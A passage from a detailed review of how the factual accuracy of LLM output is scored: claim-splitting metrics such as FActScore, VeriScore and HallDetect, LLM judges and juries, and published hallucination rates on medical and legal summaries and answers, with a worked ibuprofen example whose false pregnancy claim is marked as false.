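*f*(*y*) = (number of claims that the verification corpus supports) / *n*

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over only the prompts it answers, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

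The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the corpus supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the documents in the corpus don't conflict. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Medicine and law often don't, because guidelines disagree and courts overrule earlier decisions. For example, a corpus that contains both *Casey* and *Dobbs* supports two incompatible statements of US abortion law.

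The *FActScore* paper does not penalize answers with few claims, which Min and colleagues list as a limitation, but their software does so by default. The code, as reproduced on uithub, multiplies the score by exp(1 − 10/*n*) if an answer has ten claims or fewer, where *n* is the number of claims. The multiplier is 1 for ten claims, 0.37 for five and 0.10 for three. The instructions on Ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* page say that ten claims correspond to roughly two sentences and that users can turn the penalty off by setting gamma to 0. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025), a version for medical answers, leaves the penalty out. Two studies can therefore both report a "FActScore" for the same short answers and get very different numbers.

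### One medical answer in five claims

Suppose a patient asks about ibuprofen and a chatbot replies: "Ibuprofen is an NSAID that relieves pain and lowers fever. If you have an active stomach ulcer, you should not take it. It is safe throughout pregnancy." (An NSAID is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug.) The last sentence is false, because ibuprofen can harm the baby in later pregnancy. The answer and all the labels below are illustrative. A good splitter might produce these claims:

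| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is an NSAID. | Supported |
| Ibuprofen relieves pain. | Supported |
| Ibuprofen lowers fever. | Supported |
| If a person has an active stomach ulcer, they should not take ibuprofen. | Supported |
| Ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy. | Unsupported |

The score is 4/5 = 0.80. It changes if the splitter makes a mistake, even though the patient still reads the same answer:

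| What the splitter does | Supported claims | Score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces the five claims above | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Repeats a true claim in other words | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Repeats the false claim in other words | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Loses the "if" condition | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Drops two true claims | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Drops the false claim and one true claim | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

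Without its condition, the fourth claim becomes "You should not take ibuprofen", which no drug reference supports as general advice. In a real example of this error from Huang and colleagues, FActScore's prompt split a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon" into three claims that the sentence did not assert outright: "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist".

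The bottom row is the most worrying, because the dangerous claim disappears and the score becomes perfect. The penalty hides this by lowering every score, but it also means a splitter can make an answer look better by repeating true claims. Repeating one true claim raises the penalised score from 0.29 to 0.43.

Removing claims from the answer has a similar effect. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a filter that deletes claims weakly connected to the retrieved documents. They used 60 general-knowledge questions from each of three datasets. At the strictest setting, 96–97% of filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56–76% of unfiltered ones. But the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims and left about 50–90% of the answers empty, and an empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains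 no claims. Rehman and Yeh therefore also report how many claims and non-empty answers remain, and any score of this kind seems to need at least those figures alongside it.

### Better lists of claims: VeriScore, Core and DecMetrics

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticizes FActScore for trying to verify everything, including opinions and figures of speech. Its metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and keep the details of time, place and circumstance needed to identify it. The LLM that extracts them receives the question, up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it, so it can replace "it" in the pregnancy sentence with "ibuprofen". VeriScore then looks for evidence in up to ten Google results per claim.

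Its score also takes account of how much the answer contains. With *S* supported claims out of *n*,

precision = *S*/*n*, recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

where *K* is the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison. The score, called F1@*K*, is the harmonic mean of the two, as in QuestEval. If *K* is 5, the full ibuprofen list has precision and recall of 0.80, so its F1@5 is also 0.80. Without the false claim and one true claim, precision rises to 1.00 but recall falls to 0.60, and F1@5 is 0.75. Dropping that pair of claims therefore no longer improves the score. Dropping only the false claim still does, because it raises F1@5 to 0.89, and repeating a true claim raises it to 0.91.

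*K* depends on which models a study includes, so VeriScores from different studies aren't directly comparable. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, also redefines *K* as the median number of supported claims. This is usually lower than *K* under the earlier definition, so full recall is easier to reach.

Three human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to those of SAFE, an earlier metric that adapts FActScore's prompt, 93% of the time. The raters were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, so this is good evidence that VeriScore does what Song and colleagues intended, but it doesn't show that VeriScore keeps everything a doctor would want to check. VeriScore is designed to skip advice, so it might drop the warning about stomach ulcers. Huang and colleagues designed MedScore partly because VeriScore left out so many claims from medical answers.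 MedScore prompts the LLM to turn instructions into statements and to keep their conditions.

Some claims don't split well. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Splitting it would separate the precedent from its limits. The same is probably true of many statements about court rulings, since a ruling often applies only to particular facts.

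A claim filter is meant to correct the list of claims after splitting. According to Huang and colleagues, Core (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses entailment to remove duplicates and claims that are unfaithful to the original text. In the ibuprofen example, it should delete the repeated claim, which returns the score to 0.80. It should also delete "You should not take ibuprofen", because the original sentence entails this only for people with ulcers, and the score would then be 3/4 = 0.75. A filter can't restore the missing condition or add claims that the splitter never extracted.

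Researchers can also score the list itself. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three measures, all based on an NLI model:

- Completeness is the probability that the atomic claims, taken together, support the original text. Missing claims should lower it.
- Correctness is the share of atomic claims that the original text supports. Losing the "if" would reduce it from 5/5 to 4/5.
- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program groups claims that overlap in meaning and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of claims in each group.

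Semantic entropy for the five ibuprofen claims is ln 5 = 1.61. Adding a paraphrase of one of them lowers it to 1.56, while adding a sixth distinct claim raises it to 1.79. An answer kept as a single claim scores 0.

"Correctness" here means faithfulness to the answer, so the false pregnancy claim counts as correct. This definition matters because a splitter can correct an error in the answer while extracting claims. If it rewrote the claim as "Ibuprofen is not safe throughout pregnancy", the factuality score would rise to 1.00 even though the patient had read the opposite. The correctness measure should detect the change.

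The NLI model behind DecMetrics reached 99% accuracy on its own test data, compared with 90–94% for four standard NLI models. But its training and test examples came from the same process, which used an LLM to split 180 Wikipedia summaries. On MultiNLI, a general NLI dataset, its accuracy was only 72%, well below the standard models. The 99% accuracy may therefore not carry over to medical answers.

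### A small NLI model or a prompted LLM

Either a small NLI model or a prompted LLM can check the claims. An NLI model takes little compute and gives repeatable results. An LLM can follow detailed instructions and is better at combining several passages, but it may rely on what it learned in training instead of the passages. Min and colleagues describe a false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. An LLM labelled the claim as supported even when given retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. A separate check based on word probabilities rejected the claim using a passage that identified him as Canadian.

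HallDetect is a recent example of the NLI approach. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use an LLM to copy out the claims and an NLI model with 435 million parameters to check them. The program cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks of different lengths. Each claim gets the score

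highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

and the two values can come from different chunks. This reduces the risk that comes with taking only the strongest support, as SummaC-ZS and AlignScore do. In the earlier contract example, HallDetect would compare "The contract is void" with both the appellant's argument and the ruling that rejected it. However, the correct claim "The contract is valid" would also score poorly if the NLI model treated the appellant's argument as a contradiction.

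HallDetect subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1, so a higher result means a worse answer. A result above 0.5 flags the answer as hallucinated. If any claim scores zero or less, the result is automatically 1. This suits medicine better than an average does, because harmless true claims can't offset one that the source contradicts. HallDetect handles claims that are missing from the source less well, since their scores can fall slightly above zero. If four claims score 0.90 and an invented one scores 0.01, the result is 0.63 and HallDetect flags the answer. With 19 claims at 0.90, the same invented claim gives 0.28 and the answer passes.

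On three of four datasets, HallDetect did better than other methods that run on a consumer graphics card. One of the four consisted of biomedical questions. The LLM judges in the comparison were compressed models with 7–9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how HallDetect would compare with the best LLM judges of 2026.

When LLMs verify the claims, the choice of model can change the score a lot. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced FActScore's splitter and verifier with open models. The same GPT-4 biographies that had scored 73% and 60% with the two original versions then scored 50%. The new version ranked the ten models in the same order as the ChatGPT-based original, and its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those of both originals. But the ten models were easy to rank, since their scores on the ChatGPT-based version ranged from 17% to 73%. The other original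 version placed ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4, so small gaps between models could easily depend on the verifier.

Scores also depend on how the code interprets the verifier's reply. If the reply contains neither "true" nor "false", FActScore's code counts the claim as supported unless the reply includes a word such as "not" or "unknown", while MedScore counts the claim as false.

### Where the evidence comes from

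The choice of evidence decides whether a claim-level score measures faithfulness or factuality:

- A source document, such as a patient record, gives a measure of faithfulness. Huang and colleagues include a similar option, in which the verifier checks a chatbot's answer against the doctor's reply that it was based on.
- Wikipedia gives a measure of factuality for well-covered topics. FActScore searches only the article on the person in question, but a medical question may not have a single relevant article.
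- A specialist corpus covers the field in more depth. MedScore can search medical papers and textbooks. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from this corpus after searches turned up plots of medical films and television programmes.
- The model's own memory requires no search at all. The verifier simply decides whether the claim is true.

Checking claims from a model's memory worked badly in Min and colleagues' 2023 tests. Human annotators found support for 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies. ChatGPT, used as the verifier, rated 82.1% as supported when it relied on memory and 47.6% when it was given retrieved passages. Newer models can recall far more facts, but a verifier may still make the same factual errors as the model it is checking, especially if both had similar training data.

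A metric can misjudge a claim when retrieval doesn't find the evidence. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts from ChatGPT with retrieval, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. The corpus can also be incomplete. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web. "Unsupported" therefore covers false claims, true claims missing from the corpus, and true claims for which the search failed. People checked a sample of 320 claims for VeriScore and found that web results contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore labels both groups "unsupported", so one minus its precision is not the rate of false statements.

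### Judges and juries

An LLM judge can also grade a whole answer at once. G-Eval, from Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues in 2023, gives the judge a task description and a criterion such as consistency with the source. The judge writes a list of evaluation steps, then uses them to choose a grade, often from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each. If the probabilities are 0.1 for a grade of 2, 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, the score is 0.2 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.1. This score reflects some of the judge's uncertainty, but a doctor can't use it to find which statement is wrong.

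Ready-made "faithfulness" scores can work quite differently from one another. Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating answers from retrieved documents, splits the answer into statements and calculates the share that the documents support. Its faithfulness score is closer to FActScore than to G-Eval. A Ragas score of 0.80 means that the documents support 80% of the statements, which can't be inferred from a judge's grade of 4 out of 5.

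Oukelmoun and colleagues list several concerns about LLM judges, including cost, poor reproducibility and a tendency to prefer their own output. This tendency could affect Rehman and Yeh's results, because in each experiment the same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and labelled the claims.

A jury uses several judges, ideally from different developers. Each one grades the answer or claim separately, and the program takes the majority label or averages the grades. MedFactEval uses a majority vote to decide whether a summary includes facts that doctors consider essential. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80% of the time. Judges with similar training data probably fall in between.

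The voting rule also affects how strict a jury is. One version of FActScore combines an LLM with the check based on word probabilities and accepts a claim only if both accept it. This rule cut the error in InstructGPT's overall score from 14.1 percentage points with the LLM alone to 1.4. But for PerplexityAI, a search-based system with more accurate biographies, the error rose from 0.1 points to 9.9 because the rule rejected too many true claims.

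## What scores LLMs have received on medical and legal tasks

Published scores for medical and legal text range from below 0.4 to nearly 1. Much of that spread comes from differences in the task, the metric and the rules for counting errors, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them. Most of the models tested are also out of date, so a score from 2023 is weak evidence about the systems that doctors and lawyers use in late 2026.

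### Six datasets and two metrics

In 2023, Hung and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and two small open models, GPT4All-J and GPT4All-MPT, on medical and legal tasks. They also trained a second version of each small model on about 13,000 examples from each field, making five variants in all. They scored the outputs with QAFactEval, using references, and with UniEval, which they describe as covering all four of its qualities, not just consistency. The ranges below run from the worst variant to the best.

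| Dataset | Task | QAFactEval | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCTSum | Summarise trial reports | 0.76–0.94 | 0.83–0.94 |
| PubMedQA | Answer research questions with yes, no or maybe | 0.51–0.85 | 0.75–0.76 |
| iCliniq | Answer patients' questions | 0.42–0.60 | 0.57–0.59 |
| CaseHold | Choose a court's holding from a list | 0.57–0.75 | 0.91–0.97 |
| BillSum | Summarise bills | 0.37–0.58 | 0.79–0.88 |
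| LawStackExchange | Answer legal questions | 0.40–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 |

Free-form answers to patients and to people with legal questions scored poorly on both metrics. The scores don't show whether the models had less relevant knowledge for these questions or gave good answers that differed from the reference, which contains only one of the many good ways to answer a patient.

UniEval scores barely differed between models on some tasks. All five variants scored within 0.02 of each other on patients' questions, although GPT-3.5-turbo was more than ten times the size of the others. The top-scoring model also depended on the metric. GPT-3.5-turbo had the top UniEval score on four of the six datasets and the top QAFactEval score on none. Extra training raised QAFactEval scores in 9 of 12 comparisons, but it lowered GPT4All-MPT's score on PubMedQA from 0.85 to 0.68.

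Individual scores can be very misleading. GPT4All-J replied "(Yes, No, Maybe)" to one prompt, apparently repeating part of the question instead of answering it. This reply scored 0.5 on QAFactEval and 0.946 on UniEval, which is higher than the model's average UniEval score on any of the six datasets.

Hung and colleagues observe that only some models on some datasets scored above 90%, and they infer that LLMs were not yet suitable for high-risk fields. Only 10 of the 60 scores exceed 0.90, and nine of those come from UniEval. But the inference is weak, because neither metric measures the share of statements that are correct, and the study contains no evidence that a score of 0.90 on either one separates safe models from unsafe ones. A sound answer to a patient could score 0.5 on QAFactEval because it makes different points from the doctor's reply. Even if every score had exceeded 0.90, that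 wouldn't have shown that the models were ready, given the 0.946 for "(Yes, No, Maybe)".

The conclusion was probably right in 2023, but the better evidence for it comes from the answers the researchers read themselves. Two automatic safety metrics, SafetyKit and Detoxify, gave every variant more than 0.94 on every dataset. When the researchers read 10 medical and 10 legal answers chosen at random, they found problems in eight of the medical ones and three of the legal ones. One medical answer referred to pictures the patient had supposedly sent, which the model could not have viewed. Another recommended cleaning a dog bite, where the reference answer called for an injection.

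These safety metrics mainly detect offensive language, which bad medical advice usually doesn't contain. With only ten answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of problematic medical answers runs from about 44% to 97%. Even 44% is hard to reconcile with a safety score above 0.94.

### Summaries of judgments and cancer research

In *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs* (2023), Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh measured the faithfulness of summaries of 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments, using models that included GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (2024), they added 100 UK Supreme Court judgments, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Many models could not process a whole judgment, so the researchers usually split it into pieces of up to 1,024 words, had the models summarise each piece and joined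 the results.

On the UK judgments, SummaC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. Precision for names (NEPrec) was mostly above 0.88, and precision for numbers (NumPrec) was always above 0.91. The table shows six of the 19 combinations of model and prompt.

| Model and prompt | SummaC | NEPrec | NumPrec |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, detailed instruction | 0.677 | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with a longer input limit | 0.644 | 0.956 | 0.981 |
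| GPT-4 Turbo, working from an extract | 0.641 | 0.927 | 0.984 |
| LegLED, a small legal model | 0.628 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with "Tl;Dr" | 0.595 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Llama 2 70B, short instruction | 0.558 | 0.906 | 0.921 |

Faithful sentences that condense several paragraphs of a judgment will often get low SummaC scores, so these scores are not error rates. The models' rankings also differed by metric. The text-davinci-003 summaries in the first row had the best SummaC score of all 19 but were close to the bottom on names. GPT-4 Turbo with the "Tl;Dr" prompt tied for first on names and came 14th on SummaC.

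LegLED, a model trained on US securities lawsuits, inserted American courts and statutes into summaries of Indian cases. In one summary, the "U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York" found an Indian judicial officer guilty of contempt. Yet LegLED's SummaC score on the Indian judgments was 0.656, higher than that of any GPT-4 Turbo variant, so a law firm choosing between the two models on SummaC alone would have picked LegLED. Its NEPrec score of 0.719 was the lowest in the table.

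Further training on 7,030 Indian judgments and their summaries raised LegLED's SummaC score to 0.855, and the researchers no longer saw American courts mentioned in its output.

The researchers found other errors too:

- GPT-3.5-turbo gave sums of 26,500 and 27,000 rupees where the judgment had 29,500, and cited a section of the Indian Penal Code that the judgment never mentions.
- text-davinci-003 reported a claim for £4.5 million. The judgment mentions US$2.5 million and, elsewhere, a clause 4.5.
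- LegLED turned Justice N. Chandrasekhara Aiyar into "Chandrasekhar A. Lama of the Presidency of the United Kingdom".
- GPT-3.5-turbo named four people as appellants guilty of contempt of court. They were the appellants' lawyers.

The last error is probably the most damaging, and NEPrec would give it full credit because all four names appear in the judgment.

The 2024 paper reports errors in almost all the summaries the researchers checked by hand. This is not an error rate, because they looked in particular at sentences with low SummaC scores and at names and numbers that had no match in the source. A random sample might have contained fewer errors, but it might also have revealed more like the one about the lawyers, which this method tends to miss.

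Deroy and colleagues also tried to repair the summaries with a program that replaced each name or number not found in the judgment with the most similar one that was. This raised NumPrec for GPT-3.5-turbo on Indian cases from 0.956 to 0.984. However, NumPrec counts any number from the source as a match, so this kind of repair is almost certain to raise the score. The program correctly changed 26,500 rupees to 29,500. In another sentence, it restored Justice Aiyar's name but left the date of the ruling as 1 February 2020, although he sat on the court in the 1950s.

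Three senior law students rated the factuality of summaries from five systems on a scale from 1 to 5, using 25 documents from each dataset. On the UK judgments, GPT-3.5-turbo with the longer input limit got the highest rating, 4.06. CaseSummarizer got the lowest, 3.62, even though it scores a perfect 1.0 on all three consistency metrics because it only copies sentences from the judgment. A copied sentence can still mislead, for example if "he" seems to refer to a different person outside the original paragraph. The students agreed only moderately on factuality (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, which is a version of kappa for more than two raters), so small gaps between systems mean little.

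Human writers scored far worse than LLMs in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026). The study compared scientific summaries of prostate cancer papers, which ten LLMs wrote using only the title and abstract, with 121 plain-language summaries that people had written for other cancer papers. A panel of five LLMs split the summaries into facts and voted on whether the title and abstract supported each one. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three voted against it. By this measure, an average of 40.6% of the facts in the human summaries were hallucinated, compared with 9.6% in the LLM summaries.

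This doesn't show that people make four times as many mistakes, because a statement can be true without appearing in the abstract. Someone writing for patients might helpfully explain that the prostate is a gland below the bladder. The abstract of a prostate cancer paper won't contain that explanation, so the panel should flag it as unsupported. Stenzl and colleagues think added context like this probably explains much of the gap. A human writer may also have taken a detail from the full paper that the abstract leaves out, and the panel would flag that too. The BBC journalists in the study by Maynez and colleagues had a high rate of unsupported content for much the same reason.

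The datasets also differ. LLMs wrote the scientific summaries, which were about prostate cancer, while people wrote the plain-language summaries, which covered a mixture of cancers. Any of these differences could affect the rate. A fairer test would compare plain-language summaries of the same papers by people and by LLMs, and check both against the full text.

All five judges on the panel were among the ten models that wrote the summaries, so a preference for output like their own could have lowered the LLMs' rate. For the reported rates, a fact needed three of the five votes to pass, but the panel agreed best with human experts (a kappa of 0.67) when a fact needed four. The four-vote rule would have given higher rates for both groups. The study appeared in June 2026, but its judges were mostly models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

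### Answers to medical and legal questions

The studies of answers rely on web searches or on facts that the researchers prepared. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) relies on web searches. GPT-4 wrote exam-style questions from 2,519 biomedical papers, and 8,573 questions remained after filtering out those that didn't make sense without the paper. GPT-4o split each answer into claims, and a search-based model from the company Perplexity labelled each claim true or false. The DAHL score is the share of true claims in an answer, averaged over all answers.

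| Model | Parameters | DAHL score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 0.94 |
| Qwen-2 | 72 billion | 0.90 |
| Qwen-2 | 7 billion | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.5 billion | 0.76 |
| MPT | 7 billion | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's score means that the checker marked about one in 16 of its claims as false. Its lead is hard to interpret because the open models were base versions not trained to follow instructions, GPT-4o's answers were about twice as long as theirs, and GPT-4o also split its own answers into claims. Within the Qwen-2 family, where the comparison is cleaner, the score rose steeply up to 7 billion parameters and then by only 0.01 when the model became ten times larger.

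The rules for leaving out answers affect all these scores. Seo and colleagues excluded replies such as "I don't know", as well as any answer with a claim that the checker labelled "unknown". If an answer had nine true claims and the checker couldn't tell whether a tenth, about an obscure enzyme, was true, they would leave the whole answer out of the average, whereas VeriScore would keep it and count the tenth claim as unsupported. If models make more mistakes on obscure topics, excluding these answers makes the models look more accurate than they are.

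Two human annotators also scored 99 of the answers. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the automatic DAHL scores, which therefore accounted for about 30% of the variation in the human scores. This correlation may be strong enough to rank models that are far apart, but it is too weak to judge a single answer.

*AdversaRiskQA*, by Szelestey and colleagues, is a narrower test of whether a model corrects a false statement in the question. Each of its 400 prompts contains a confidently stated falsehood followed by a related question. In one, the falsehood is that drinking milk protects against prostate cancer, and the question is how diet affects the risk of the disease. Half the prompts are about health, a quarter about law and a quarter about finance. GPT-5-mini was given the true fact, the false premise and the model's answer, and judged whether a reader would realise that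 the premise was false. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that passed.

Some models often returned nothing, repeated the prompt or printed stray instructions instead of answering. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy once with these failures counted as incorrect and once without the 175 prompts on which at least one model had failed. The percentages below combine the basic and advanced questions in each field.

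| Model | Health, all 200 | Health, 95 kept | Law, all 100 | Law, 60 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 71.0 | 93.7 | 71.0 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.5 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.5 | 77.9 | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0 | 80.0 | 63.0 | 68.3 |

GPT-5 leads by a wide margin when every prompt counts, but Qwen3-Next-80B leads after the filter. Qwen3-Next-80B had failed on 94 of the 400 prompts, more than any other model, while GPT-5 had failed on none. Qwen3-Next-80B's filtered lead in law is only two questions out of 60. The filter helps explain why a model scored badly, but the unfiltered figures are probably better for choosing a model for a clinic or law office, because a blank reply doesn't help the user. Many of the failures were on questions about police powers, pregnancy or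 mental health, which safety training may have stopped the model from answering, so the filter removed a disproportionate number of sensitive questions.

A model can have low accuracy here even if the rest of its answer is true. For example, one prompt claims that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason, then asks who authorises a search warrant. "A judge" correctly answers the question but fails because it does not correct the false claim. Five of the six models failed this prompt. Whether they should have corrected the premise is debatable, though a lawyer would presumably want them to.

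The researchers also checked answers from one model, Qwen3-30B, by splitting them into facts and looking for each one on the web. They scored the answers with F1@8, which works like VeriScore's F1@*K* with *K* set to eight. On basic legal questions, the model scored 82.7% with the false premise and 68.7% without it. Answer length probably explains much of the difference, since the model gave 8.1 facts on average with the false premise and 6.4 without. An answer with six facts, all correct, has a recall of 6/8, so it can't score above 86%. The model was instructed to be concise, but F1@8 lowers the score of any answer with fewer than eight correct facts. In the other fields and at the other difficulty levels, false premises had little effect.

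### Newer models and answers with citations

Several 2026 studies ask newer models to cite a source for each claim, and they report much higher hallucination rates. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 opening questions each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding, for *HalluHard*. Another LLM then asked follow-up questions. For all topics except coding, an automatic judge searched for each cited source, opened the full text where it could, and checked whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as hallucinated.

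In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 30% with web search and 60% without. GPT-5.2 with web search also had a rate of roughly 30%. Both models now have successors. These rates are averages over all four fields, including coding, so they are not estimates for medicine or law alone. Errors became more common later in the conversations, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

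These rates are much higher than those from LongFact, an older test of long answers. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, even without web search. Models of about the same generation can therefore have a rate of 1% or 30%, depending on the test. LongFact asks about topics that the web covers well, while *HalluHard* deliberately asks about obscure ones. *HalluHard* also requires a citation, so a true statement with the wrong source counts against the model. The 30% rate is therefore more relevant to a lawyer who will rely on the citations than to a patient who won't open them.

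The citation format a model is told to use can change its score. *Med-V1* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered 40 medical questions under seven different citation instructions. The researchers matched each citation to a real article, then used a small verification model to check whether the article supported the claim. When GPT-5 had to cite PMIDs, the identification numbers of the PubMed database, 85.7% of the matched claims lacked support. When it had to cite DOIs, another identifier, the rate was 47.5%. GPT-4o's rates were 96.3% with PMIDs and above 80% with DOIs. GPT-5 had the same medical knowledge under both instructions. It probably produced plausible PMIDs that belonged to unrelated articles, so the 85.7% reflects a failure to recall numbers more than a lack of medical knowledge.

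Mistakes by the verifier can inflate a rate too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), from November 2026, describes a system that checks each claim in an answer against European heart guidelines and rewrites any that the guidelines refute. The researchers went through all 606 claims that the verifier had marked as refuted:

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
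|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| An error by the verifier | 235 | 39% |
| A difference between sources | 50 | 8% |
| A difference between versions of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

Reporting all 606 flagged claims as hallucinations would have more than doubled the confirmed count of 284. The true total could be higher than that, because the audit covered only flagged claims and would not include any false claims the verifier missed.

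*PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, counts a claim as an error only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both mark it as incorrect after searching the web. This rule should remove many false alarms, but it also discards every real error that only one model flags. For the same answers, the resulting error rate can never be higher than the rate from either model alone.

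## Do the scores agree with experts on summaries?

A score for a model's summaries is useful only if it roughly matches the judgments of experts who read the same summaries. Researchers have tested this on summaries of news articles, bills, medical papers and patient records. Agreement with experts ranged from almost none to more than a single physician achieves. The metrics explain part of this variation, but much of it comes from how often errors occur and how well the experts agree with each other.

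### News, bills and medical papers

Ramprasad and colleagues took 50 news articles, 50 legal bills and 50 PubMed papers. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, a small open model from Google, each summarised every document, which gave 100 summaries per field. Two experts in each field marked the summary sentences that the source did not support. The study paid linguists $30 an hour to check the news summaries, attorneys $40 for the legal ones and doctors $50 for the medical ones. These rates help explain why samples in this kind of research are small.

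The news summaries had the most errors, averaging 0.44 unsupported sentences each, compared with 0.38 for bills and 0.16 for PubMed papers. Errors in the news summaries were more often extrinsic, meaning that they added details from outside the article, while errors in the bill and PubMed summaries tended to misstate the source. Ramprasad and colleagues suspect that the models added outside details to news summaries because they had seen more news in training. The models also copied more wording from the PubMed papers, and copied sentences rarely contradict their source.

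The metrics did best on news too. The first five rows of this table are Spearman correlations with factuality, and the last is the two experts' agreement (kappa) on whether a summary contained any error.

| | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Share of three-word sequences copied from the source | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
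| Kappa between the two experts | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

A program that only counts copied three-word sequences (the copying row) tracked factuality slightly better than all four metrics in every field. Much of the metrics' success on news may therefore also come from copying, since a summary that stays close to its source's wording is easy to match and usually faithful.

Ramprasad and colleagues warn that the PubMed figures are unreliable because errors were so rare. If 15 of 100 summaries contained one error each, and a perfect metric scored all 15 below the other 85, Spearman's correlation would still be only about 0.62, because the 85 sound summaries tie in the experts' ranking while the metric spreads them out. With 100 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around QAFactEval's 0.09 runs from about −0.11 to 0.28. The doctors gave the same verdict on 85% of the summaries, but their kappa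 was only 0.15, so they mostly disagreed about which ones were faulty. No metric could match such labels closely. We can therefore learn little from the PubMed column about whether the metrics work on medical papers.

The drop from news to bills is harder to dismiss. Rare errors can't explain it, because errors were nearly as common in summaries of bills as in summaries of news. The confidence intervals for QAFactEval also barely overlap (roughly 0.43 to 0.70 on news and 0.08 to 0.44 on bills). Still, the attorneys' kappa on individual sentences was only 0.17, and two attorneys' judgments of bill summaries are weak evidence about legal text in general. Both models are also obsolete. If newer ones make fewer errors, the same experiment would need far more than 100 summaries per field.

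### Plain-language summaries of trials

In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked experts for more detailed judgments. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, an early open model, each rewrote the abstracts of 115 clinical trials in plain language, giving 345 summaries. Two fifth-year medical students rated how well each summary conveyed the trial's population, intervention, comparator (what the control group received) and outcomes, as well as its results. They scored each of these 4 if it was accurate, 3 if vague or slightly inaccurate, 2 if seriously inaccurate and 1 if missing.

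The table shows how each metric's overall score correlated with these ratings across individual summaries. For the last column, GPT-4 extracted the five elements from the texts and then compared them.

| Element | QAFactEval | QuestEval | AlignScore | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 with extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Intervention | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
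| Comparator | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Outcome | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Results | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Average rating | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

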